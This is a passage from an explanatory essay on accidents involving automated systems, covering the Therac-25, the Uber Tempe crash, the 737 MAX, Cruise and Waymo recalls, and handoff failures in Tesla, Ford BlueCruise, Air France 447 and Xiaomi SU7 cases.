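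The display showed that the patient had received only 6 of the 202 units the operator had requested, so she pressed the key to continue. The machine had actually given him an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rads, around 90 to 140 times the prescribed 180. The room's video monitor was unplugged and its intercom was broken, so she didn't know anything was wrong until he pounded on the door. He died five months later.

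The underlying flaw was a race condition, in which the result depends on which of several tasks finishes first. Tasks such as reading the keyboard and setting up the machine shared memory but weren't properly coordinated, so a fast edit could change the screen without fully updating the machine's setup. AECL's engineers spent a day testing the Tyler machine and couldn't reproduce the malfunction. The hospital put it back into service on April 7, and four days later it overdosed another patient.

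Operators had little reason to take the error message seriously. *Medical Devices*, a later account based on the same investigation, reports that a machine at another clinic had about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Most malfunction messages did not concern patient safety, and an operator involved in one of the accidents testified that her training had left her believing an overdose was virtually impossible. Like the Metro's controllers, she saw so many harmless alarms that a serious one didn't stand out.

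The strongest evidence about the Therac-25's missing hardware interlocks comes from the Therac-20. Its software had related bugs, but its interlocks kept them from injuring anyone. The comparison is imperfect because the machines differed in other ways too, but it suggests that the interlocks mattered more than the quality of the code.

The race condition was a component fault, since the program did not do what its designers intended. But the deaths also depended on AECL's decision to rely so heavily on the code for safety without an independent backup.

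### Why hardware methods fit software poorly

Engineers often estimate a machine's reliability by measuring how often its parts fail and combining those rates. One tool for this is a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it. The estimate doesn't account for any failures the engineers leave out. An analysis for the Washington Metro in 1980 omitted failures of the track circuits, and AECL's 1983 fault tree for the Therac-25 omitted software errors.

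AECL's analysis included the computer, but only as hardware that might break. It put the probability of "Computer selects wrong mode" at 4 in a billion, without explaining the figure. If this meant the chance per treatment, the fault would be expected about once in 250 million treatments, far more than 11 machines could ever have given.

The analysis also noted, correctly, that software doesn't wear out. But a software bug is there from the start, and it causes a failure whenever the right conditions come up. An engineer can test a bearing when it is new and replace it before wear makes it fail, but that approach doesn't work for a bug. The Tyler machine treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident. The code hadn't changed in that time, but the operator had become fast enough at typing to make quick edits.

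This makes a clean record harder to interpret. AECL's quality assurance manager said the software had been tested through 2,700 hours of use. If there were no failures in that time, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the failure rate at one in 900 hours, far higher than a few in a billion. Even that bound holds only if later operators use the machine the way the testers did.

Fixing a suspect part doesn't always prevent more accidents. After a radiation overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL blamed a small switch that sensed the position of the machine's turntable. It modified the switch and told customers the machine was safer, but more overdoses followed.

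Copies of a program also share all its bugs. Running it on two computers protects against a broken computer, but if both receive the same inputs with the same timing, they will produce the same error. This matches the case in the sensor calculation where all failures are shared. Physical parts can share design flaws too, as the Metro's modules did, but they also fail individually, from causes such as a loose cable or corrosion.

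A second program is a useful backup only if its code differs from the first's. AECL said that the Therac-20 and Therac-25 programs had been developed independently from a common base. Its quality assurance manager didn't know that they shared some routines until a bug behind one of the accidents turned up in both. A mechanical interlock is a better backup because it doesn't depend on the code. After the 1987 recall, AECL added hardware safeguards to the Therac-25.

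## Specification errors: when the machine does what it was designed to do

Better maintenance does not help with specification errors, because no part is broken. At Fort Totten, by contrast, Metro could find the failed modules and replace them.

Specification errors are common. A British study of control systems traced more failures to the specification than to any other stage, and the driverless mine trucks that slid on wet roads were operating as designed. The most detailed evidence on how these errors kill people comes from the crash of an Uber test car in 2018 and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019.

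### Four ways a working design can be wrong

One accident can involve several of these:

- Nobody listed the situation. Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, describes a driverless shuttle that stopped behind a truck. The truck slowly backed up, and its driver expected the shuttle to back up too, as a person would have. The shuttle had no rule for this and could not reverse, so they collided.
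- The designers made a false assumption about people, such as that pedestrians cross at crosswalks or that pilots will recognize an unfamiliar malfunction within seconds.
- Someone switched off or weakened a safety function because it was a nuisance. There is often a good reason to do this, since a car that brakes hard for shadows can hurt its passengers or cause a rear-end crash.
- A rule is right in general and harmful in one case. A car should usually pull over after a collision, but not if there is a person underneath it.

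### The Tempe crash, second by second

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. The road was dry and had streetlights, and the system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

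The software first classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted where the object would go, based on its past positions and a typical goal for its class. For example, the goal for a vehicle in a traffic lane was to keep moving along that lane.

Whenever the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's past positions and so no longer had a record of its direction. It assigned no goal to objects in the "other" class and treated them as stationary. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians unless they were near a crosswalk. The software could still have predicted Herzberg's path from her movement, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

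| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
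| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency and holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm and starts to slow gradually |

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software predicted that Herzberg would stay out of the car's way. At 3.9 seconds, when the car was 243 feet from the point of impact, the software had enough of her positions to predict her path. But it had classified her as a vehicle, so it predicted that she would travel along the next lane instead of crossing it.

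Uber's engineers had defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 meters per second squared (about 0.7 g) or for a very sudden change in braking. In an emergency, the software held back the brakes for one second, or until the driver took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It gave the driver no warning during that second. Afterward, it braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. If a collision was unavoidable, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

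Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because of false alarms. The software's incorrect prediction was probably a more important error than the delay. Within the software's braking limits, the car needed roughly 140 feet to stop from 45 miles per hour. It was about 160 feet away 2.6 seconds before impact, so a correct prediction then would probably have saved Herzberg. The car was only about 70 feet away when the software detected an emergency. Removing the delay alone would have changed little, because the software would not brake hard if the car could no longer stop within those limits.

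The limits mattered more. Tempe police estimated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. At that rate, braking from the start of the emergency would have roughly halved its speed before impact, even if the brakes took a third of a second to act. The car actually hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

The safety driver was supposed to take over in such cases, but she was distracted by her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor.

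Designers have to plan for classifier mistakes, even though the wrong classifications here could count as a component fault because the software was supposed to recognize pedestrians. If the software had kept Herzberg's past positions whenever it reclassified her, it could have detected an object crossing the road without identifying it. After the crash, Uber made this change and also let the software brake hard to reduce the severity of a collision it could not prevent.

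### How Uber came to use this design

Uber knew that people cross roads away from crosswalks. Its test drivers encountered them regularly and were trained to look out for them, but its software did not account for them.

In *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, Macrae (2022) looks for the organizational causes of such gaps in 48 public documents on the crash, including NTSB files, Uber's safety reviews and press investigations. He groups the causes into five kinds: structural, organizational, technological, cultural and epistemic (problems with what people know or fail to learn).

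Uber seems to have limited its cars' braking partly to make rides more comfortable. In November 2017, it reportedly set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride, and a few days later it removed the emergency braking. Uber did need to do something about false alarms, because its cars braked and swerved so much that one safety driver reportedly got a mild concussion.

But the frequent false alarms were also a sign that the system wasn't ready. In the three weeks before the crash, people reportedly had to take over from the cars every one to three miles. Holding back the brakes made the ride smoother, but it didn't make the software better at telling hazards from harmless objects.

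Uber also weakened its other safeguards. In October 2017, it reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one. It also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Macrae notes that this simpler system would probably have prevented the fatal collision. The software left emergencies to the driver, who no longer had a colleague or an independent automatic brake as backup.

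Uber had no safety management system and no dedicated safety manager, so no one was responsible for reviewing these changes together. Staff who thought the cars were unsafe could not halt testing, and some serious near misses reportedly went unreviewed for days. Managers also closely tracked how many miles the cars drove themselves, a poor measure of whether they were getting safer.

Some of these details come from press reports based on accounts from company insiders, so they are weaker evidence than the NTSB's data. Macrae calls his framework provisional because it rests on a single crash. His five kinds of cause also overlap heavily, so they work better as a checklist for investigators than as a way to count causes.

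### The 737 MAX crashes

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were nearly new 737 MAX 8s, and on both flights an automatic function repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too steep, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to bring the nose down. The aircraft had a sensor for this angle on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

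Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. But as long as the sensor showed a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after they released the switches, with no limit on the number of repeats. On the Lion Air flight, it activated more than 20 times. The captain countered it repeatedly, then handed control to the first officer, who did not counter it enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

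Pilots could stop MCAS by using two switches between their seats to cut power to the stabilizer's motor. Boeing assumed that pilots would treat an unwanted activation like any other runaway stabilizer and follow the existing procedure. Before the first crash, its manuals for MAX pilots did not explain MCAS. Boeing had also rejected an indicator light for MCAS, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*.

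The assumption about pilots helps explain why Boeing accepted a single sensor. In aircraft certification, the worse a failure's effects, the rarer it has to be. The usual limit is about one in 100,000 flight hours for a "major" failure and one in a billion for a "catastrophic" one. Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major because it assumed pilots would quickly counter it.

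If 350 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year, one failure per 100,000 hours would mean about ten unintended activations a year. That rate is tolerable only if nearly every crew can deal with them. Federal guidance assumed a response within about four seconds, but in 2012 one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator.

In NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), investigators expressed concern that the pilots in both accidents had not responded as these assumptions required. The false sensor reading activated MCAS and also set off other alarms. On the Ethiopian flight, alarms shook, clacked and lit up around the cockpit, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *NTSB cites competing pilot warnings and flawed safety assumptions* (2019). Aerospace America reports that the many alerts could add to pilots' workload and did not immediately lead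 the crews to the correct procedure. Boeing had not tested how pilots would react to the full set of alerts.

Cummings suggests another reason nobody caught the problem. NASA rates the maturity of a technology from 1 to 9. The 737 had been flying for more than 50 years and was clearly a 9. She argues that people treated the new software as equally mature because it was part of an old aircraft, although it was probably only a 5 or 6.

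### How far the sensor fault explains the crashes

Each crash began with a false sensor reading. The faulty sensor on the Lion Air aircraft was a replacement that read about 21 degrees too high. If the sensors had worked, MCAS would not have activated and neither flight would have crashed in this way.

But on an older 737, the same reading would have set off alarms without repeatedly moving the stabilizer. Comparing the MAX's two sensors would have shown that they disagreed, and Boeing later added this comparison. It also limited MCAS to one activation each time the angle became too steep, and reduced its power so that pilots could always overcome it with the control column. Any of these changes would probably have saved both flights, even with the faulty sensors.

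The night before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault with a different crew. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they cut the power to the stabilizer's motor and reached their destination. Pilots could handle the fault, as Boeing had assumed, but of the three crews known to have faced it, only this one succeeded.

The Ethiopian crew also cut the power, as the procedure required. By then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabilizer by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

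A sensor fault triggered the MAX crashes, but the design allowed one bad reading to bring down an airliner. Turkish Airlines 1951, another 737, had the same weakness. In both designs, the automation acted on one of two sensors, and Boeing relied on the crew to notice when something was wrong. The MAX crashes were therefore mainly specification errors, with a handoff failure built into the design.

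### Rules that are right most of the time

A crash in San Francisco on October 2, 2023 shows how a sensible safety rule can cause harm. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors company. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her too, and stopped with her underneath.

Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after some collisions so that they would not block traffic. When one of the cars hit a woman, its software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, for which pulling over was the right response. The car dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over, at up to about 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

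The wrong classification was part of the problem, as in Tempe. The rule also let the car move after a collision when the software had not located the person. A human driver who had just hit someone and could no longer see her would probably have stayed still and got out to look. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay in place after similar collisions.

Waymo's cars had a similar problem with school buses. Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. In the fall of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them.

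The cause was a rule against getting in the way of priority vehicles, which include school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the rule had been in the software for some time without causing this behavior. In August 2025, Waymo released an update that changed how the software predicted other road users' actions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that the car was blocking the bus and should move on.

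Both the rule and the better predictions were reasonable, and testing either alone might not have revealed the problem. Police issued 12 citations for the behavior between late September and mid-November. Nobody was hurt, but the behavior was dangerous because children cross the road in front of a stopped bus.

### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

In May 2026, Waymo told Fox Business that its cars drove through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day (*Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*). Despite this experience, the cars repeatedly entered stretches of freeway that crews had closed for roadworks.

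NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 of these events. Six happened in Phoenix in April, when cars drove past signs for closed ramps. Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it had changed how it handled closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. In some cases, the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

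At 10,000 construction zones a day, 13 events in the 38 days from the first to the last would be about one per 30,000 zones. The rate on freeways must have been higher, because the 10,000 includes city streets. Five of the events happened in Phoenix on one day and seven in the Bay Area on another. One would expect such clusters from a common-mode failure, since every car runs the same software.

Waymo suspended its freeway service in May and updated its software in June. The new version was better at recognizing construction zones and slowed the car when it might be in one. All the driverless cars had it by June 29, and public freeway rides began to return on July 29, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

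On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). Six days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions" despite earlier corrections. The department also cited a Waymo that tried to pass highway patrol cars holding back traffic, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets.

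Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, so they provide little direct evidence about death rates. But a car driving fast among road workers could easily kill someone. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, so it would not reflect this danger even if someone had been hurt.

Waymo's cars have mishandled other situations. In April 2026, one came to an impassable flooded road, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo changed its operations the same day, but the next month floodwater stranded or delayed several of its cars in Atlanta. In another case, a car obeyed a police officer's directions at an intersection until something briefly blocked the officer, and a collision followed. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo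 finished updating its software for this problem on November 6.

### Whether a company can fix the whole fleet

Defenders of automation can reply that specification errors are easier to correct than human ones, because a company can correct every copy of its software within days, while a driver who learns from a mistake improves only their own driving. Waymo, for example, installed its school bus fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17, 2025.

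This seems to have worked in some cases. The revised MCAS went into service in late 2020, after regulators had grounded the MAX for 20 months, and the model had no further fatal crashes through 2025. Uber told the NTSB that its new software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact, according to Fortune (2019). Uber's claim is weaker evidence, because its engineers had studied that crash and knew what the software had to detect.

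The school bus fix was less successful. The NTSB is investigating incidents that happened in Austin, Texas, in January 2026, two months after Waymo updated every car. In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the fix was adequate and found that most of the incidents happened after Waymo completed it, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

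Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). Later changes may have solved the problem, although violations lead to citations only if someone reports the car.

On freeways, the new software did not stop cars from entering closed lanes. It isn't clear whether the November incident had the same cause as those in the spring. Waymo has since recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The company was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane problem when it announced the recall.

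Updates can also spread errors. The school bus problem appeared because of an update to the whole fleet, and the cars were otherwise driving normally. A flawed update can put the same error in thousands of cars in a week, whereas a human driver's bad habit endangers only the people nearby.

Machines may also keep running while a fix is being developed. After the Lion Air crash, US regulators reminded pilots how to stop a runaway stabilizer, and Boeing began revising MCAS. A Federal Aviation Administration analysis estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. Regulators let the MAX keep flying, and the Ethiopian crash happened four months after the Lion Air crash, before the new software was ready.

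The benefit of fleet-wide fixes depends on how rare the remaining problems are. Suppose a fleet's software mishandles 1,000 kinds of situation, each of which comes up once every 100 million miles on average. The fleet will fail about once every 100,000 miles. If engineers perfectly fix each kind the first time it comes up, only about 5 percent of the kinds (e^−3) will remain after 300 million miles, and failures will be about 95 percent less frequent.

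Now suppose there are 10,000 kinds of failure, each occurring once in a billion miles. The fleet starts with the same failure rate. If engineers fix every kind they see, 74 percent of the kinds (e^−0.3) will still remain after 300 million miles, and the failure rate will have fallen by only 26 percent.

In 2021, Cummings doubted that engineers could solve the problem by collecting more examples of what the software got wrong. Driverless cars have since become much better than her article would suggest, but Waymo's failures partly support her. School buses and roadworks are common, and Waymo's cars handle most of them correctly but fail on unusual ones, such as a bus that the software predicts is waiting for the car to move. A fix for "school buses" or "construction zones" may cover only the versions that engineers have already seen.

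## Handoff failures: when a person is expected to watch or take over

Designers who can't plan for every situation often rely on a person to deal with the rest. A handoff failure happens when that person doesn't or can't act in time. Boeing relied on pilots to stop MCAS, and Uber relied on a safety driver who was looking at her phone.

People are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works, and they tend to get worse at it as the machine improves, so handoff failures involve more than ordinary carelessness.

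### The job that automation leaves to people

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate partly because they consider human operators unreliable, but can automate only the tasks they know how to specify. The operator has to do the rest, which is mostly watching the machine and taking over when something goes wrong.

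Experiments had already shown that even motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. Taking over is also hard, because it requires skills that fade without practice and a sense of what the process is doing, which operators build up by controlling it. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over from a machine in an emergency doesn't have that time, and probably faces an unusual situation, because the machine handles the usual ones. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, since their operators get the least practice.

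Airliners became far safer as their cockpits became more automated, so handoff failures don't imply that automation makes work more dangerous overall. Bainbridge's argument is about the accidents that remain.

In a partly automated car, such an accident usually develops over many trips. The system steers for hundreds of miles without trouble, and the driver learns that nothing bad happens when she looks at her phone. She looks for longer and loses track of the traffic around her. Then the car meets something it can't handle. Any alert comes late, and often there is none because the system hasn't detected the problem. She crashes if she can't look up, work out what is happening, choose what to do, and steer or brake in time.

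Good evidence supports the early steps. Several studies reviewed by NTSB investigators found that drivers use phones and screens more, and look away from the road longer, when partial automation is on. Drivers also did this more with one manufacturer's newer system, which could steer longer without interruption, than with its older one. In another study, drivers whose cars required hands on the wheel got a hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of earlier research, found that drivers who turned to other tasks were less aware of their situation than people driving manually.

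Drivers may pay less attention as a machine becomes more reliable, which can cancel out the improvement. Suppose a car needs its driver to step in once every 1,000 miles, and the driver misses 1 percent of these moments, or one every 100,000 miles. Engineers then make the system ten times more reliable, so it needs help only once every 10,000 miles, but drivers relax and miss 10 percent of the moments. There is still one miss every 100,000 miles. The figures are invented, but they show why a system's own failure rate isn't enough to predict how often it will crash.

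### What happens when the automation fails

A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments that compared more and less automated versions of the same task, such as monitoring a process or directing drones. For each experiment, it ranked the versions by how much the machine did and by how well people performed, then used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the two rankings agreed. Tau runs from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order).

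As automation increased, performance improved while the system worked (an average tau of 0.51) but worsened when the system failed and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). The negative effect was much stronger, at −0.90, when the more automated version chose or carried out actions instead of only providing information. Partial driving automation steers and brakes, so it falls in the group with the stronger negative effect.

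The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks because it appears to come from only two experiments. Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and the rankings recorded whether a difference was statistically significant, but not how large it was. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that experimental data can predict how people will perform in complex workplaces, which they consider essentially unpredictable. The direction of the effect is probably right, but the numbers are a poor basis for forecasting accidents.

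### How long a takeover takes

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. In a typical study, people sat in a driving simulator with the automation on, often with another task to do. Researchers measured how long they took to brake, steer or press a button after an alert or a hazard.

The average was 2.72 seconds, or 2.14 seconds for partial automation alone. Averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from a test that gave people a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry.

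In comparisons within studies, people took an average of 1.33 seconds longer to take over when they were holding a device such as a phone. They were one second faster when they had already done one takeover in the experiment, which suggests that a first takeover, the kind that matters on the road, is slower than the averages imply.

Real takeover times could also be longer for other reasons. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and participants knew they were in an experiment. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that averages hide much slower drivers, and that these outliers are the ones who collide. A driver who takes six seconds may crash in a situation that a driver who takes 2.7 seconds would usually handle safely.

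Some records show faster takeovers. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of the research, gives an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds, based on 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. Records of this kind usually come from test drivers, whose job is to watch the road.

A fast response isn't always a good one, since a driver can grab the wheel before understanding the situation. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that many real takeovers have no alert from which to measure a response. Without an alert, the driver may or may not notice a problem and act.

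When cars do alert the driver to take over, the alert can come far too late. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real cars, both of which alerted the driver only about half a second before leaving their lane.

### Two early Tesla crashes

In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into the side of a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. It was the first fatal crash of a partly automated car that the NTSB investigated. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, and in that time the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

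In March 2018, another Tesla on Autopilot steered out of its lane in Mountain View, California, and hit a highway barrier, killing its driver, who had been playing a game on his phone.

Both cars monitored the driver's attention by sensing force on the steering wheel. The NTSB urged manufacturers to find a better method. Ford, which didn't yet sell such cars, later chose a camera that tracks the driver's eyes.

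### The Ford BlueCruise crashes

Ford's partial automation system, BlueCruise, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways. In early 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es using it in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at night, eight days apart, killing three people in total. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact.

The first crash was in San Antonio, Texas, on February 24. The Ford was going 74.7 mph in the center lane of a freeway when it hit a Honda that had stopped there, killing the Honda's driver. Investigators never established why he had stopped, but his blood alcohol was about four times the legal limit. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda had been in view for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds. Another driver had just changed lanes to avoid the Honda.

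The Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. Over the last five seconds, his eyes moved as follows:

| Looking at | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Screen | 1.4 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Screen | 1.6 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Screen | 1.0 |
| Road | 0.2 |

He looked at the road for a total of one second, in glances too short for him to tell that the Honda wasn't moving. The camera system still classified him as attentive. It gave an alert only after a driver looked away for five seconds straight, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. In principle, a driver could look away for about 96 percent of a trip without getting an alert.

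This driver did get alerts 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, because he had looked away for at least five seconds each time. He looked back at the screen after both alerts.

The second crash was in Philadelphia on March 3, at 3:16 a.m. A Prius had broken down in the left lane of a freeway, and the driver of an Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A Ford going 72.4 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph speed limit hit the Elantra and killed both men, who were outside or getting out of their cars.

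The NTSB estimated the Ford driver's blood alcohol at roughly twice the legal limit. The camera recorded her as looking at the road for all of the last five seconds, but a picture from two seconds before the crash shows her holding what looks like a phone near the top of the steering wheel.

Investigators put a test driver in the same position in another Mach-E and had him look at a phone. The system consistently recorded him as looking through the windshield. The camera sat on the steering column and faced the driver, so it couldn't detect an object blocking his view between the top of the wheel and the windshield.

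### Whether the drivers had time

The distance a car travels before its driver responds is its speed multiplied by the takeover time. The car then travels further while it brakes. The table uses the 2.72-second average takeover time and the NTSB's braking assumptions of a 0.2-second delay followed by a deceleration of 1 g.

| | San Antonio, 74.7 mph | Philadelphia, 72.4 mph | Philadelphia at the 45 mph limit |
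|---|---|---|---|
| Distance covered in 2.72 seconds | 300 feet | 290 feet | 180 feet |
| Braking distance | 210 feet | 200 feet | 80 feet |
| Total needed to stop | 510 feet | 490 feet | 260 feet |
| Distance at which the stopped car came into view | 1,300 feet | 524 feet | 524 feet |
| Slowest response that would avoid a crash | 10 seconds | 3.1 seconds | 6.7 seconds |

The San Antonio driver could have looked at the screen for several more seconds, then looked up properly and still stopped in time.

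The Philadelphia driver had almost no time to spare. In Zhang and colleagues' data, people holding a device took 3.61 seconds on average to respond, which would have been too slow at her speed. She may have had even less time than the table shows, because a car ahead of her swerved around the stopped vehicles and could have blocked her view of them until then. At the speed limit, she would probably have had enough time even for a slow response.

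BlueCruise allowed that speed. Ford's cars have a feature that adjusts the cruising speed to the posted limit, but drivers can use BlueCruise without it, and it was probably off in this crash. The feature might not have helped much even if it had been on, because drivers can set it to go up to 20 mph over the limit. BlueCruise also stayed available in the work zone because the lanes were still wide enough.

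The NTSB found that the probable cause in Philadelphia was the driver's failure to respond, caused by alcohol and by distraction due to overreliance on the automation. Overreliance means using an automated system without properly watching it, or in situations it can't handle. The agency listed her speed and Ford's failure to build speed control into BlueCruise properly as contributing factors. In San Antonio, it blamed distraction and overreliance, and listed the car's inability to detect the Honda as a contributing factor.

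Both crashes were also specification errors. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control is designed not to slow down for vehicles its sensors have never detected moving, because the sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars. Automatic emergency braking is a separate system, but Ford told investigators it wouldn't expect current versions to respond reliably to a stopped car at night and at highway speed, so the driver was in effect the only protection.

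### Air France 447

Pilots are better trained than drivers and usually have more time to take over. On June 1, 2009, the crew of an Air France Airbus A330 had more than four minutes between the autopilot disconnecting and the crash, but all 228 people on board died.

The aircraft was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at night, at 35,000 feet. The captain had just gone to rest, leaving two copilots at the controls. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and their readings no longer matched. The flight computers detected this, and the autopilot switched off.

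Turkish Airlines 1951 and the 737 MAX lacked the safeguard of comparing sensors in this way. It prevents the automation from acting on a bad reading but then leaves the pilots to fly the aircraft, so it works only if they can.

The pilots only had to hold the aircraft steady until the readings came back, which took about a minute. Instead, the copilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. Flight envelope protection would normally have prevented this, but the flight computers had disabled it when they lost reliable airspeed readings.

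A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never mentioned it. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded in its 2012 report that the crew never understood that the aircraft had stalled. The captain came back to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and couldn't work out what was happening either. The aircraft hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection.

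The design of the stall warning made the situation harder to understand. When the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, the system treated the readings behind the warning as invalid, and the warning stopped. When the copilot correctly but briefly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. He could easily have concluded that he was making things worse.

The accident therefore had all three kinds of cause: a component fault in the probes, a specification error in the stall warning and a failed handoff. The handoff matters most, because crews on other A330s and A340s had lost their airspeed readings in the same way and landed safely. Neither copilot had practiced flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. Bainbridge had predicted something close to this combination of a rare emergency, unused skills and pilots with no clear sense of what the aircraft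 was doing.

### The Xiaomi SU7 crash

On March 29, 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric sedan was driving itself at 116 kilometers per hour on an expressway in Anhui province, China. Roadworks had closed its lane ahead. The car hit a concrete barrier and caught fire, and the three young women inside died.

Xiaomi published a timeline from the car's data a few days later. At 10:44:24 p.m., the system warned of an obstacle and began to slow the car. One second later, the driver took over, steering left and pressing the brake pedal about a third of the way down. The car hit the barrier between 10:44:26 and 10:44:28, at about 97 kilometers per hour.

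Based on the timestamps, the car traveled about 60 to 120 meters between the warning and the barrier. Stopping from 116 kilometers per hour takes about 60 meters under the same braking assumptions as for the Fords. A driver who responded in 2.14 seconds, the average for partial automation, would have traveled another 70 meters before braking and would have hit the barrier. This driver responded in about half that time, and might have stopped if she had braked fully at once and the true distance was near the top of the range.

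The data come from the company, which had an interest in how people interpreted them. If the data are right, the driver did nearly everything one could reasonably expect after the warning. She could have noticed the roadworks earlier, and the car had given her a distraction alert about 16 minutes before the crash and a hands-off alert about eight minutes before. But a system that hands over control two to four seconds before reaching a concrete barrier at this speed relies on the driver already watching.

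### The manufacturers' position

Carmakers say the driver remains responsible whenever partial automation is on. Ford warns drivers in its manual, "You are responsible for keeping your eyes on the road at all times." Tesla gives similar warnings. NHTSA agrees, and the engineering definition of Level 2 also makes the driver responsible.

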